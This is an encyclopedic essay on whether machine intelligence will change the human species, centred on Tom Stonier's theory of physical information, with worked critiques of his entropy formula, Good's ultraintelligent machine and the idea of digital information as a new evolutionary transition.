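# Machine intelligence and the long-term future of the human species

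## The question, its 1980s setting and the basic concepts

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the capacity of artificial systems to solve problems, learn and act towards goals. Since the 1980s biologists, roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that it could change what the human species becomes over centuries or longer. They disagree about whether machines would replace humans or join with them, and about whether either outcome would be a loss. Others doubt that the species will change much.

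Claims of this kind are hard to test. A forecast that a computer will beat the world chess champion by a given year can be checked when that year arrives, but nobody now alive is likely to see how a claim about the year 3000 turns out. Readers have to judge such a claim by the reasons its author gives.

Writers on the subject also tend not to separate three claims that need different support. The ability claim is that machines will match or exceed human intellect. The species claim is that this will change what the human species is or becomes, and the value claim is that the change will be good or bad. The biologist Tom Stonier (1984) made all three within a few paragraphs of *Thinking about thinking machines*, an article for the home-computer magazine *Creative Computing*. He expected computers to match every human mental faculty in time, including emotional ones, and then to surpass them.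 He asked whether machine intelligence inside human society might matter as much as the first self-copying molecules on the early Earth, and took this to imply that humanity had begun to evolve beyond itself. He thought it would be a mistake to stand still, because technology had steadily improved the human condition. This is weak support for a value claim, because earlier technology improved the lives of people who remained human, which leaves open whether a change that replaced them would benefit anyone.

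The ability claim and the species claim can also each be true without the other. Stonier's article predicts that children raised on good educational software would differ from other children almost as a new sub-species, "Homo sapiens cerebrus", and would come to dominate people who did without the new tools. This species claim requires only that computers teach well. Conversely, a machine could outdo every living mathematician without changing human bodies, families or reproduction. Test results, including those of the AI systems of 2026, are therefore direct evidence about the ability claim but only indirect evidence about the species claim. They cannot settle the value claim, which is a question of ethics.

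### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Later writers usually start from a definition by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A program that beats every chess grandmaster or every chemist does not meet this definition unless it also outdoes the best people at every other intellectual activity.

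Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Later writers used this feedback to argue that the outcome depends on how people make the first superhuman systems.

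He was not the first to think along these lines. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers and eventually take control. Muehlhauser also traces Good's own argument to a 1959 paper. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in conversation of an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) says that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers the creation of superhuman intellect the essence of the idea.

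Good's paper makes all three claims, about ability, the species and value, with a different degree of confidence in each. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He said the human race might either gain a good chance of surviving indefinitely or become redundant. His estimate of the machine's value was half joking. An economist had put the worth of John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, while granting that "the sign is uncertain". He called his conclusions opinions. The century ended without such a machine, but his definition of one is still used.

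The physicist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a human-level machine at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. This step in his reasoning deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If each further gain in ability costs much more than the last, machines could reach the human level and stay near it for a long time.

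### The setting in the 1980s

The AI that companies were buying twenty years later had little in common with Good's machine. The main product was the expert system, a program that combines deep knowledge of a narrow specialty with a reasoning engine that draws conclusions from it. Richard Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, described how the boom in these systems was set off by commercial "shells", which came with the reasoning engine already built, so a firm only had to write down what its own experts knew. A 1988 conference in Avignon included systems for assigning airline gates, handling pension funds, planning the maintenance of nuclear power plants and assisting anaesthetists. Most industrial robots of the time had almost no intelligence. They repeated a fixed series of movements and could not see the parts in front of them.

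Governments were spending heavily. In October 1981 Japan invited about 90 foreign scientists to a conference in Tokyo, where it announced its Fifth Generation Project to develop powerful intelligent computers and asked other countries to take part. Rosenberg wrote that these countries remembered what Japan had done in consumer electronics and started their own programmes. The United States Department of Defense launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. In his essay *The Technological Change of Reality* (1988), the German AI researcher Wolfgang Bibel described the European ESPRIT and British Alvey programmes as part of a technological race that Japan had started.

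Meanwhile, cheap microcomputers put programmable machines into ordinary homes. Stonier expected children to learn reading, writing and arithmetic from them, and schools to turn to sport, field trips and social skills. He also noticed that engineers already used computers to design the next generation of computers, whereas no one had used a steam engine to design another. This raised the question of whether computers would one day do all of this work without people.

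Most worries at the time concerned the coming years and decades. Rosenberg grouped them under work, privacy, decision-making and social organisation. Rosenberg also raised a less familiar worry, that once a firm has turned a field's expertise into a program, people may take the program's version as the only one and no longer see that experts disagree. Bibel feared that a hardware or software fault would set off a nuclear exchange. He also pointed to the two and a half million unemployed in Germany, though he thought people might be just as happy with less work if they shared it fairly.

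Writers of the period also discussed the long-term question. In *Mental Processes*, published in the *London Review of Books*, Christopher Longuet-Higgins (1988) wrote that the computer had gone in twenty years from something of a joke to a threat to human dignity. He asked whether an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" was about to displace humanity, or whether the whole picture came from an overheated imagination. Among the firm sceptics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that expert systems could never fully capture expertise, and the political theorist Langdon Winner compared the enthusiasts to children who imagine that their dolls can talk. Rosenberg took futuristic projections seriously enough to list the questions they raise, but told his readers to examine their assumptions. A pension-fund program could not show what would become of a species, so writers who made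 long-run claims had to bring in ideas from outside computing.

### Information, entropy and replicators

Three of those ideas come up again and again. Two are quantities with exact formulas, and writers have often confused them.

The engineer Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. He treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and measured the uncertainty that the choice removes:

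H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message, the sum runs over all of them, and the answer is in bits. A toss of a fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, so H = −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads gives only 0.15 bits because it is likely, while the rarer tails gives 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. A coin with two heads gives 0 bits. With a good code, a clerk could therefore send the results of a million tosses of the bent coin in fewer than half a million binary digits.

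Shannon left meaning out of his measure of information because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether it decides who kicks off in a football match or who goes to prison. Anyone who uses Shannon's measure to draw conclusions about knowledge, intelligence or progress therefore needs a separate argument to connect them.

Entropy is older and comes from the study of heat. David Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, a review of how the two quantities relate, explain the version due to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

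S = k log W

S is the entropy, k is Boltzmann's constant, log is the natural logarithm, and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Suppose a box holds four gas particles and an observer can see only how many are in the left half. One arrangement puts all four on the left, so W = 1 and the entropy is zero. Six arrangements put two on each side, so the entropy is k log 6, or about 1.8k. With a hundred particles, roughly 10²⁹ arrangements give an even split and only one puts them all on the left. An everyday object contains something like 10²³ particles. A drop of ink spreads through a tank of water and does not gather itself up again because there are vastly more ways for the ink to be spread out, although no law of motion forbids its return.

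The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs generalised Boltzmann's entropy to S = −k Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each microscopic state. If all W states are equally likely, each p is 1/W and the formula reduces to S = k log W. Shannon's expression differs from Gibbs's only in the constant and the base of the logarithm, and Shannon named his quantity entropy. According to a well-known story, which some historians doubt, von Neumann recommended the name because nobody knows what entropy really is, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

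The name has caused confusion ever since. In Shannon's theory, a source of random letters produces the most information, because each letter is as hard to guess as possible, and a source that prints only the letter A produces none. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used essentially the same mathematics in the same year but interpreted it the opposite way, with information measuring how organised a system is and entropy how disorganised. A crystal, with its atoms in a regular pattern, is therefore rich in information for Wiener and poor in it for Shannon. Bawden and Robinson conclude that information is neither the same as entropy nor its opposite. They also question whether entropy belongs to the object alone, because W counts the arrangements that an observer cannot tell apart, and an observer with a better thermometer can tell more of them apart. Both points matter for Stonier's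 later theory, in which information is organisation that exists in matter and energy whether or not anyone reads it.

The third idea, the replicator, comes from biology. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, or causes other things to copy it, with small variations that affect how often further copies appear. Genes are the standard example. Cells copy them with occasional errors, and a few of those errors leave the organism with more offspring. Small differences compound quickly. If one variant leaves three copies in each generation and another leaves two, then after ten generations a single ancestor of the first has 59,049 descendants and a single ancestor of the second has 1,024. This happens without anyone intending or foreseeing it, whereas Good's machines improve because a designer sets out to improve them. His argument does not depend on replication, but arguments that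 treat machines as the next stage of evolution do depend on replicators, or on something that serves the same function.

### The main views and the evidence for them

Six views have shaped the debate.

- Stonier held that information is a physical quantity, and that it evolves through life and humans into machines.
- Some biologists regard digital information as a new major evolutionary transition, meaning a change in how living things store and pass on information, or in what counts as an individual.
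- Believers in succession expect machines to take over from biological humans as the carriers of civilisation.
- Believers in merger expect humans and machines to become parts of the same minds or organisms.
- Another group expects the outcome to depend on how people build the first superhuman systems, and above all on what goals those systems have.
- Sceptics expect machine intelligence to remain a technology that the species uses and that does not transform it.

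Writers offer three kinds of evidence for these views, each with a typical weakness. Some start from a theory of what evolves. If evolution is fundamentally about information, and organisms are only its carriers, then a change of carrier from cells to circuits would be one more step in an old process. Such a theory can suggest a direction but not a date, and it persuades only people who already accept that information is what evolves.

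Other writers extrapolate curves, usually of computing speed or cost. Good did some of this in 1965. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, compared that with the roughly five billion neurons of the human cortex, and inferred that his machine would have to perform many operations at once, as the brain does. Such curves yield dates, but the dates are only as good as the assumption that the measured quantity is what limits progress. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) at the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of AI, rejected that assumption in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suspected that the main obstacle was software, and that overcoming it would take new insight rather than faster hardware.

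Analogies with past transitions are the most vivid evidence, but also the easiest to fit to different conclusions. Stonier compared the computer with the steam engine, the first farms, the first weapons of human ancestors and the origin of life, likening machine intelligence to the first self-copying molecules. Yudkowsky and colleagues also used the origin of life, but likened humanity to those molecules. The first strand of RNA able to copy itself was a crude replicator that mattered because it came first, and they thought humans were probably a crude form of intelligence that matters for the same reason. Stonier concluded that humanity should keep moving forward. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that the values of the first self-improving machines could shape civilisations far larger than one planet, so people should take great care over those values.

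## Tom Stonier's view that information evolves through humans into machines

Tom Stonier (1927–1999) was a German-born biologist who emigrated to the United States in 1939. He first became known for *Nuclear Disaster* (1964), on the biological effects of a 20-megaton nuclear explosion in Manhattan, and from 1975 he held a chair in science and society at Bradford University in England. According to *1 J/degree K = 10(23) bits* (2006), a blog post marking his birthday, he was an early advocate of computers in schools and followed their rise with an interest in how they would affect human biology.

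Tom Stonier's paper "Machine intelligence and the long-term future of the human species" appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 1988. He had been working on the subject for some years and continued until his death. The steps of the argument given here come from the articles, books and letter he wrote between 1980 and 1999, not from the 1988 paper itself.

### From matter to machines

Stonier started from physics. In his account, science began by studying matter and then spent two hundred years on energy. He wanted to add information as a further basic property of the universe. In *Information Physics* (1990), a chapter of his book *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe*, he wrote that information exists whether or not anyone perceives or understands it, and that "it does not have to have meaning to exist". On this view, a crystal inside a rock that nobody has opened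 contains information because its atoms form a regular pattern.

Stonier defended the idea by comparing information with energy. In *Definition of information* (1999), a letter to an enquirer, Jim Logan, that he also posted to a mailing list of information scientists, he pointed out that the concept of energy is only a few centuries old. Physicists did not understand that one form of energy turns into another until the mid-nineteenth century, and only then could they write equations for the conversion. He thought the science of information in 1999 was about as advanced as the science of energy at the end of the eighteenth century. He had also speculated about particles of information, which he called infons, though he told Logan that the point was to draw attention to information's physical reality.

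The comparison shows that a vague concept can become exact, but many do not. Late eighteenth-century chemists also counted heat as a basic substance, which they called caloric, but physicists later abandoned the idea.

Stonier then told Logan that adding information to an organised system can make it more organised, as when later improvements make an invention more efficient, and that the same holds for living things and languages. Some information systems also need simpler ones to exist. Speech, for example, needs brains, and brains need cells. In *Objektivistički pristup informaciji Toma Stoniera*, a Croatian thesis on the theory, Robert Janus (2017) describes the resulting large hierarchy as running from quarks to human beings.

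Stonier regarded intelligence as an advanced product of this process. He placed microorganisms, people and machines on the same spectrum. This makes it easier to accept that a machine could be intelligent, but only because his definition already includes machines. Even if a thermostat and a physicist are both on that spectrum, this does not show whether a machine descended from the thermostat will ever do physics.

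In 1984 Stonier had only asked whether machine intelligence might matter as much as the first self-copying molecules. In *Beyond Information* (1992), he asserted that it did. He called machine intelligence the most important development on the planet since the origin of life, and wrote that it had "set into motion irreversible processes" that would lead to an evolutionary discontinuity. He compared human society to the energy-rich soup of molecules on the early Earth, and machine intelligence to the molecules in it that began to copy themselves. The counterpart to life was what he called pure "Intelligence", a new way of organising matter, energy and life.

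Stonier's comparison of society to the primordial soup fits his earlier work. In *The Natural History of Humanity*, Stonier (1980) began the human story before humans existed, with a hominid society that had grown out of older primate societies and an environment that selected its form. If society came before the human species, then the species is one product of societies, and they might produce another.

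One weakness of the comparison is that computers do not copy themselves, which is what made the first self-copying molecules important. Stonier recognised this in 1984 and asked whether computers would one day replicate without human help. He wrote that ruling this out would be like looking at an aeroplane in 1910 and declaring that it would never reach the moon. He later sketched how an automated factory might come to reproduce itself.

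Computer designs are already replicators in a loose sense, since firms copy the ones that sell and drop the rest. But buyers do the selecting, so a design spreads because it suits people. To evolve in a direction of their own, machines would have to control the mines, factories and power supply as well as the designs.

Stonier wrote in 1992 that machine intelligence "presages the progression of the human species" into a form that people today would not recognise as human. In support, he cited Richard Forsyth and Chris Naylor, who wrote in 1985 that humanity had opened two Pandora's boxes at once, genetic engineering and knowledge engineering (the period's name for building expert systems), and that they probably contained "the seeds of our successors".

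In Stonier's own sentence, the species progresses into a new form and so still exists at the end, whereas the remark he quoted describes successors, who are different beings. We can't tell from the primordial soup which outcome to expect. Many of its molecules became working parts of cells, which suggests that people might become parts of some larger intelligence. But as far as anyone knows, none of the first self-copying molecules still survives on its own outside cells, which suggests that whatever a new form of organisation leaves behind might not survive.

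### The formula

Stonier wanted more than an analogy, and in *Information and Entropy* (1990), another chapter of the book, he set out a mathematical relationship. He took his starting point from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who gave a series of lectures in Dublin in 1943 on how living things stay orderly while the universe around them runs down. As Bawden and Robinson recount, Schrödinger wrote Boltzmann's entropy formula for a lay audience as

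S = k log D

where D, a measure of the disorder of a body's atoms, stands in for W, the number of microscopic arrangements. Schrödinger said that organisms feed on "negative entropy". Plants get it from sunlight, and animals get it from food whose molecules are already well ordered.

Dividing both sides by k and taking exponentials gives the disorder in terms of the entropy:

D = exp(S/k)

Stonier then assumed that information varies inversely with disorder, so that a body with twice as many possible arrangements has half the information:

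I = c / D

Putting the two together gives his result:

I = c exp(−S/k)

The constant c is the information a system would have at zero entropy, since exp(0) = 1, and is also the most it could have. For the box of four gas particles, the single arrangement with all four on the left gives I = c, and the even split, with its six arrangements, gives I = c/6.

The algebra is correct, but everything after Schrödinger's formula depends on the assumption I = c/D, which is a choice about how to use the word "information". If c is the same for every system, this assumption also implies, awkwardly, that two boxes contain less information than one. Two boxes side by side, each with an even split, have 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements, so the pair has information c/36 while each box alone has c/6. Stonier could avoid this only by letting c grow with the size of the system.

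Logarithms give a more sensible scale. If a system goes from entropy S₁ to entropy S₂, the change in its information in bits is

log₂(I₂/I₁) = −(S₂ − S₁) / (k ln 2)

On this scale, the information in separate boxes adds up, and c drops out. Moving the four particles from an even split into the left half adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Shannon's theory instead assigns those 2.6 bits to the even split. An observer who sees an even split still needs that much information to know which of the six arrangements is present, so for Shannon the more disordered box contains more information.

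Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693, so one joule per kelvin of entropy corresponds to 1 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 0.693), or about 10²³ bits. The birthday post about Stonier uses this conversion as its title, and the conversion has good independent support. *Deep down things* (Bawden and Robinson, 2013), a discussion of the ways in which information is physical, describes how Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit raises physical entropy by k ln 2. In 2012 experimenters confirmed the relation by measuring the heat released when a single bit is erased. The conversion is therefore sound physics, but the conclusions Stonier drew from it are disputed.

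### What a block of ice is worth

Stonier's 1990 book covers the information content of a crystal. This is easy to calculate for ice, although the figures that follow are not his.

A mole of water, which weighs 18 grams, gives off about 6,010 joules of heat when it freezes at 273 kelvin. Its entropy falls by the heat divided by the temperature, or 22 joules per kelvin. Each joule per kelvin corresponds to about 10²³ bits, so the ice gains 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits. A mole contains 6 × 10²³ molecules, so the gain is 3.8 bits per molecule. This means each molecule has roughly fourteen times as many possible arrangements in liquid water as in ice.

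The same rate applies to anything that warms, cools or stores data. The table uses standard physical values and assumes a 1.4-kilogram brain that needs about 5,000 joules to warm by one degree.

| Event | Change in entropy | Change in bits on Stonier's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 grams of water freeze | −22 J/K | +2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A fever warms a brain by 1 °C | +16 J/K | −1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Someone erases a full one-terabyte disk | at least +8 × 10⁻¹¹ J/K | −8 × 10¹² |

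The ice cube gains as many bits as 290 billion full disks hold. The feverish patient loses nearly as many, yet still knows her name and the way home. A brain frozen solid would score far above a living one. The measure therefore responds almost entirely to temperature and to how tightly matter is packed, and anything a mind or a computer has learned is far too small to show up in it. A disk of random digits has practically the same entropy as a disk holding a chess program of the same length, even though only the program enables a computer to play chess.

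Stonier could fairly answer that he never offered the formula as a measure of intelligence. He put intelligence much higher in the hierarchy than crystals, and his book includes a case that supports him better, the denaturation of trypsin, an enzyme that digests protein in the gut. Trypsin is a long chain that works only when folded into a particular shape. Heat unfolds the chain, which raises its entropy and stops the enzyme from working. In this case, a biological function is lost along with the order, and 10²³ bits per joule per kelvin gives the size of the loss of order.

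But the entropy reflects only how tightly the chain was folded. Another protein of the same length, folded just as tightly into a shape that digests nothing, would get the same score. Trypsin is useful because its shape fits the proteins in food, and no measurement of trypsin alone can detect that fit. Entropy therefore cannot serve a theory about the evolution of intelligence, which needs a measure that distinguishes useful order from useless order.

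### Order, information and meaning

Stonier said that his view of information was diametrically opposite to Shannon's. Bawden and Robinson place him with Norbert Wiener, for whom information was order, although Stonier did not cite Wiener and credited Schrödinger instead. They also report that the French physicist Léon Brillouin built an influential account of science on the principle that information is negative entropy, and that in 1968 another writer showed that Brillouin's proofs work equally well with the signs reversed. If so, no experiment covered by Brillouin's theory could show that information is order rather than disorder. Stonier could still define information as order, but he could not claim that physics had discovered this.

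The choice of sign is also a problem for Stonier's account of evolution. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases, so on Stonier's formula its total information never increases. Bawden and Robinson give the universe as an example. It began as a smooth hot gas, now contains galaxies, people and books, and on current knowledge will end cold and uniform. Entropy rises throughout, so information in Stonier's sense must have been falling while life, humans and computers appeared.

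The standard solution is to look at one place at a time. The Earth can become more organised because it takes in sunlight and sends heat into space, just as a freezer can make ice because it warms the kitchen. This is Schrödinger's account of organisms, and it is correct as far as anyone knows. However, it explains only why physics permits local order to grow. It doesn't show that order must grow, or that the growth must lead from molecules to minds and then machines. Bawden and Robinson think the more promising subject is "interesting complexity", which combines pattern and randomness and is greatest in the middle of the universe's history. Stonier's formula instead gives its highest values to perfect order, such as that of an inert perfect crystal.

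A thought experiment that Bawden and Robinson adapt also shows the gap between order and meaning. Ink has spread evenly through a tank of water, and then by an extremely unlikely chance it gathers into an exact likeness of the Statue of Liberty before shrinking into a small round blob. Fewer arrangements are possible at each stage, so the entropy falls. (They write that it rises, which must be a slip, since the reason they give implies the opposite.) The blob therefore has the most information on Stonier's measure, although anyone watching would find the statue more meaningful.

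Brillouin asked a similar question about a textbook and an equal weight of waste paper. They have the same entropy for someone who wants to light a fire but different entropies for someone who wants to read, because reading requires a framework of letters and words and lighting a fire does not. *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* similarly distinguishes raw information, which is the physical state of particles and fields, from encoded information, which rests on raw information and which people can write in symbols. Stonier's formula is about raw information, while most of what people mean by intelligence, in humans or computers, involves encoded information.

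The physicist and philosopher David Wallace, whom Bawden and Robinson quote in *Deep down things*, raises a more basic objection. He argues that information is by nature about something, so he cannot make sense of the claim that the world itself is just information. Stonier did not go quite that far, because he held that the world also contains matter and energy. But a crystal's regularity is not about anything, and on Wallace's view it would become information only when somebody learned something from it, such as a geologist working out how the rock had formed.

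The later success of information in physics vindicates Stonier less than it may appear to. In 1991, a year after his book, Landauer declared that "information is physical", and many physicists have since agreed. Landauer meant that information must be stored in a physical medium and is subject to that medium's limits, which leaves open whether all physical order is information. Physicists who treat information as a conserved quantity say that burning a book does not destroy the information in it, since the text could in principle be reconstructed from the exact state of the ash, smoke and light. Stonier's information is different, because it disappears whenever organisation does. If information in the physicists' sense can be neither created nor destroyed, it cannot accumulate over evolutionary time, so it cannot be the subject of a theory of evolution.

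Bawden and Robinson think it is worth asking how information in physics, biology and society might be related, and they name Stonier as one of those who took the lead in this work. But they treat knowledge, meaning and understanding as emergent, appearing only at the level of human communication, not in physics. In their view, knowledge can grow without limit even if physical information cannot.

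Stonier replied to this kind of criticism on 6 May 1999, after Logan wrote to him about apparent contradictions between the definitions of information in Stonier's three books on the subject. Stonier blamed the assumption that one definition must fit everything. He argued that DNA, computers and human speech store information in entirely different vehicles and interpret its signals in entirely different ways, so people should talk about information systems rather than information as such. He added that more complex systems build on more primitive ones, and that the field most needed a taxonomy of them. He still rejected entropy, calling it a "ridiculous concept" that science could do away with, since a rise in entropy was only a loss of organisation and one could count the loss in bits.

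The idea of a hierarchy is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. It also explains why an ice cube can have more bits than a library without being more intelligent, since the two sets of bits belong to different levels. But if each level has its own ways of storing and interpreting information, Stonier's formula, which defines a quantity for atoms, doesn't apply several levels up, where people and computers are. He admitted in the same letter that he and his colleagues had little understanding of how one form of information converts into another, apart from the conversion between information and energy. His claim about the future of the species needed rules for the upper levels, and by his own account nobody had them. He had no time to develop them himself, as he died of cancer on 15 June, less than six weeks after writing the letter, according to *It is with great regret* (1999),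 his son Jefferson's notice to the same mailing list.

### The evidence and what would have counted against it

Apart from the physics, Stonier's case rests on history. His 1984 article compares the computer to four earlier revolutions, working backward in time, and each comparison claims more for the computer than the one before. The steam engine extended human muscles and let people do superhuman work, as computers let them do superhuman calculations. Farming made wandering hunters settle down and changed how everyone lived, and he thought the computer was about to change the home too, as the steam engine never had. The third comparison is to hominids who took up weapons, began to hunt large game and diverged from the other primates, and the fourth is to the first self-copying molecules, which led to life.

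The comparisons do not support one another, because they share no single mechanism. Farming completely changed daily life, but the farmers' descendants are still *Homo sapiens*, so a computer revolution on that scale could also leave the species unchanged. Only the comparisons with the weapons and the molecules bear on the claim about the species.

In his comparison with weapons, Stonier makes his most interesting biological claim, that among higher animals new behaviour comes first and new anatomy follows. A hominid that hunts gains from a better throwing arm, so over many generations selection favours better arms. He expected computer-taught children to dominate the rest in the same way. But natural selection works through the number of surviving offspring, and someone who earns more because of a computer does not necessarily have more children. Even if such people did, it would take a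 great many generations to produce a new sub-species. Dominance in business or politics, by contrast, can pass to other people within a few years.

The next stage of evolution cannot be predicted from a list of past stages. Life was microscopic for most of its history, and an observer during that time could not have inferred that brains would evolve, let alone when. Biologists have since defined evolutionary stages more strictly, and the physicist Frank Tipler extended the story of intelligence to the end of the universe. Stonier offers no test for what counts as a stage and no reason why there must be another.

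Stonier gave more direct reasons for expecting machines to surpass people. In 1984, electronic computers were only about four decades old, and they already did arithmetic far beyond any human's ability. He expected the other mental abilities to follow as scientists learned how the mind handles information. He thought people resisted this idea out of wounded pride, as they had when they learned that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and that humans descend from animals. The growth of computing was evidence for his view, but the point about pride was not, since people can also dislike false conclusions.

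It is hard to say what would have shown Stonier to be wrong. He expected machines to overtake people within "decades, centuries, or if need be, millenia", so a slow start could not count against him, and a sceptic in the year 2900 would still have to wait. A few results would have hurt the argument all the same:

- a proof that no machine could ever have some human mental faculty;
- a long period in which machines far surpassed people in intellect but still depended on them for manufacture and repair, which would undermine the comparison with self-copying molecules;
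- a lasting decision by the world's governments to stop building such machines, which would show that the process was reversible.

Readers could check Stonier's forecast about schools, because he expected the educational software behind it to appear in quantity during the 1980s. The forecast failed, since primary schools still teach reading, writing and arithmetic. This failure is weak evidence about the next thousand years, but it concerns the only mechanism he described in detail for changing people rather than machines.

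If machines surpassed humans at everything, that would do little to support Stonier's theory either, because Good reached a similar forecast without any theory of physical information. Evidence for the distinctive part of Stonier's theory would have to show that some measurable quantity has risen from crystals through cells and societies to computers, and that its rise explains why each appeared, requirements that negative entropy does not meet.

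The British philosopher Margaret Boden took a different view of who is in charge. Her essay *Artificial Intelligence: Cannibal or Missionary?* (Boden, 2007), which first appeared in *AI and Society* in 1987 and which Stonier cited in 1988, discussed fears that AI would put people out of work or dehumanise them. She thought AI could instead teach people to respect the enormous power and complexity of the human mind. She was more worried that the public would credit a program with far more reasoning power than it had because its answers looked like common sense, and she insisted that people should not hand over their responsibilities to such programs. In a later essay on the social impact of AI, quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Margaret A. Boden*, she wrote that which of the technology's possibilities come about "will depend largely on social and political factors", which human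 choice and public opinion can influence.

This is hard to reconcile with Stonier's "irreversible processes". Unlike the molecules on the early Earth, which could not decide whether copying should continue, people can fund machines, regulate them or refuse to build them, and they can disagree about which to do. Stonier himself allowed in 1984 that there was no reason to move into the unknown in a hurry. If people can choose the pace, they may also be able to choose the direction, and the comparison with the origin of life gives no reason to think they cannot.

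## The view that digital information is a new evolutionary transition

Stonier compared the computer with several earlier turning points but had no test for what counts as one. In 1995 the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a theory that supplies a test. Their list of eight major transitions in evolution includes the origins of chromosomes, complex cells, many-celled bodies and human societies with language. Several biologists have since argued that digital technology is starting another transition, and in 2026 Szathmáry warned that AI might start one.

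### What a transition does to its parts

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts a pattern they also noticed, in which things that could replicate independently before a transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of something larger.

Chromosomes are an early case. Suppose a primitive cell needs two free-floating genes, A and B, and has four copies of each when it divides. If each copy drifts at random into one of the two daughter cells, a given daughter gets no copy of A with probability (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. The same is true of B, so the daughter lacks at least one of the genes about 12% of the time. The genes also compete inside the cell, and whichever one the cell copies faster soon crowds out the other, although the cell needs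 both.

A mutation that joins the two genes end to end helps with both problems. Neither gene can be copied faster than the other, and any daughter that receives the joined molecule has the full set, which cuts the risk of a defective daughter to 1 in 16. The drawbacks are that the longer molecule takes more time to copy and that gene A gets copied only when B does. From then on, A spreads only if the cell that carries it does well.

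Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates the step from single cells to bodies with the example of a pond with reeds. Microbes have used up most of the oxygen in the water, so those at the surface grow best, but they need something to hold on to. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat becomes too heavy, it sinks, and cells from a surviving mat drift over and start a new one on the empty reed. The mats are now reproducing, although no cell has evolved to be part of a body. Cells that grow fast may sink their mat early, while slower cells that make more glue keep theirs afloat long enough to seed other reeds. Over many rounds, selection among mats favours cells that restrain their growth. Some cells may then specialise in building the mat and others in founding new ones, much as animals have both body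 cells and eggs or sperm.

In both cases the parts survived but lost their independence. A human skin cell leaves no descendants after the body dies. The loss is never quite complete, since a mutation can make a cell ignore the body's controls and multiply into a tumour. If people became parts in this sense, they would still exist, but they could have children only as members of the larger whole.

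Biologists later objected that the eight transitions had too little in common. When DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, for example, no group of separate organisms fused into a new one. Many biologists now reserve the term for the appearance of a new population of individuals, each built from formerly separate ones. Human society is a doubtful case by that standard because, as Rainey points out, human societies do not produce offspring societies the way a beehive founds other hives that resemble it. Like the switch to DNA, digital technology could count as a transition in how information is stored but not in individuality.

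The theory gives no reason to expect a ninth transition. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the known transitions could easily not have happened and that there might be no more.

### Bytes in DNA and on disks

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argued that a digital transition is already under way. In their view, digital code does much of what genes do. Computers copy it with far fewer errors than cells copy DNA, popular files multiply while others remain as single copies, and software uses the code to perform functions. They thought digital and biological information might compete, or might share the work in a "higher-level superorganism".

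Their most striking argument is a comparison of quantities. They started from an earlier estimate that all the cells on Earth contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so a byte of eight bits covers four positions. This gives 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. For digital storage they extrapolated from a 2011 survey and arrived at 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014, growing by 30 to 38% a year. The time until the two are equal is

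t = ln(D / B) / ln(1 + g)

where D is the information in DNA, B is the digital stock at the start and g is the annual growth rate. At 38% this is 35.5 / 0.322, or 110 years, the figure that Gillings and colleagues give. At 30% it is 135 years, so they reported only the fast end of their own range. They also mentioned plans for storage facilities of 10²⁴ bytes, a total that the world would reach in the early 2030s at their growth rates.

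| Growth per year | Years to parity from 5 × 10²¹ bytes | Years to parity from 10²⁴ bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 195 | 166 |
| 30% | 135 | 115 |
| 38% | 110 | 94 |
| 40% | 106 | 90 |

At 38% annual growth, starting with 200 times as much data shortens the time to parity by less than twenty years, while a drop in growth from 30% to 20% lengthens it by at least fifty. Parity would also require a different kind of storage. A one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so enough cards to hold 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes would weigh more than twice as much as the oceans.

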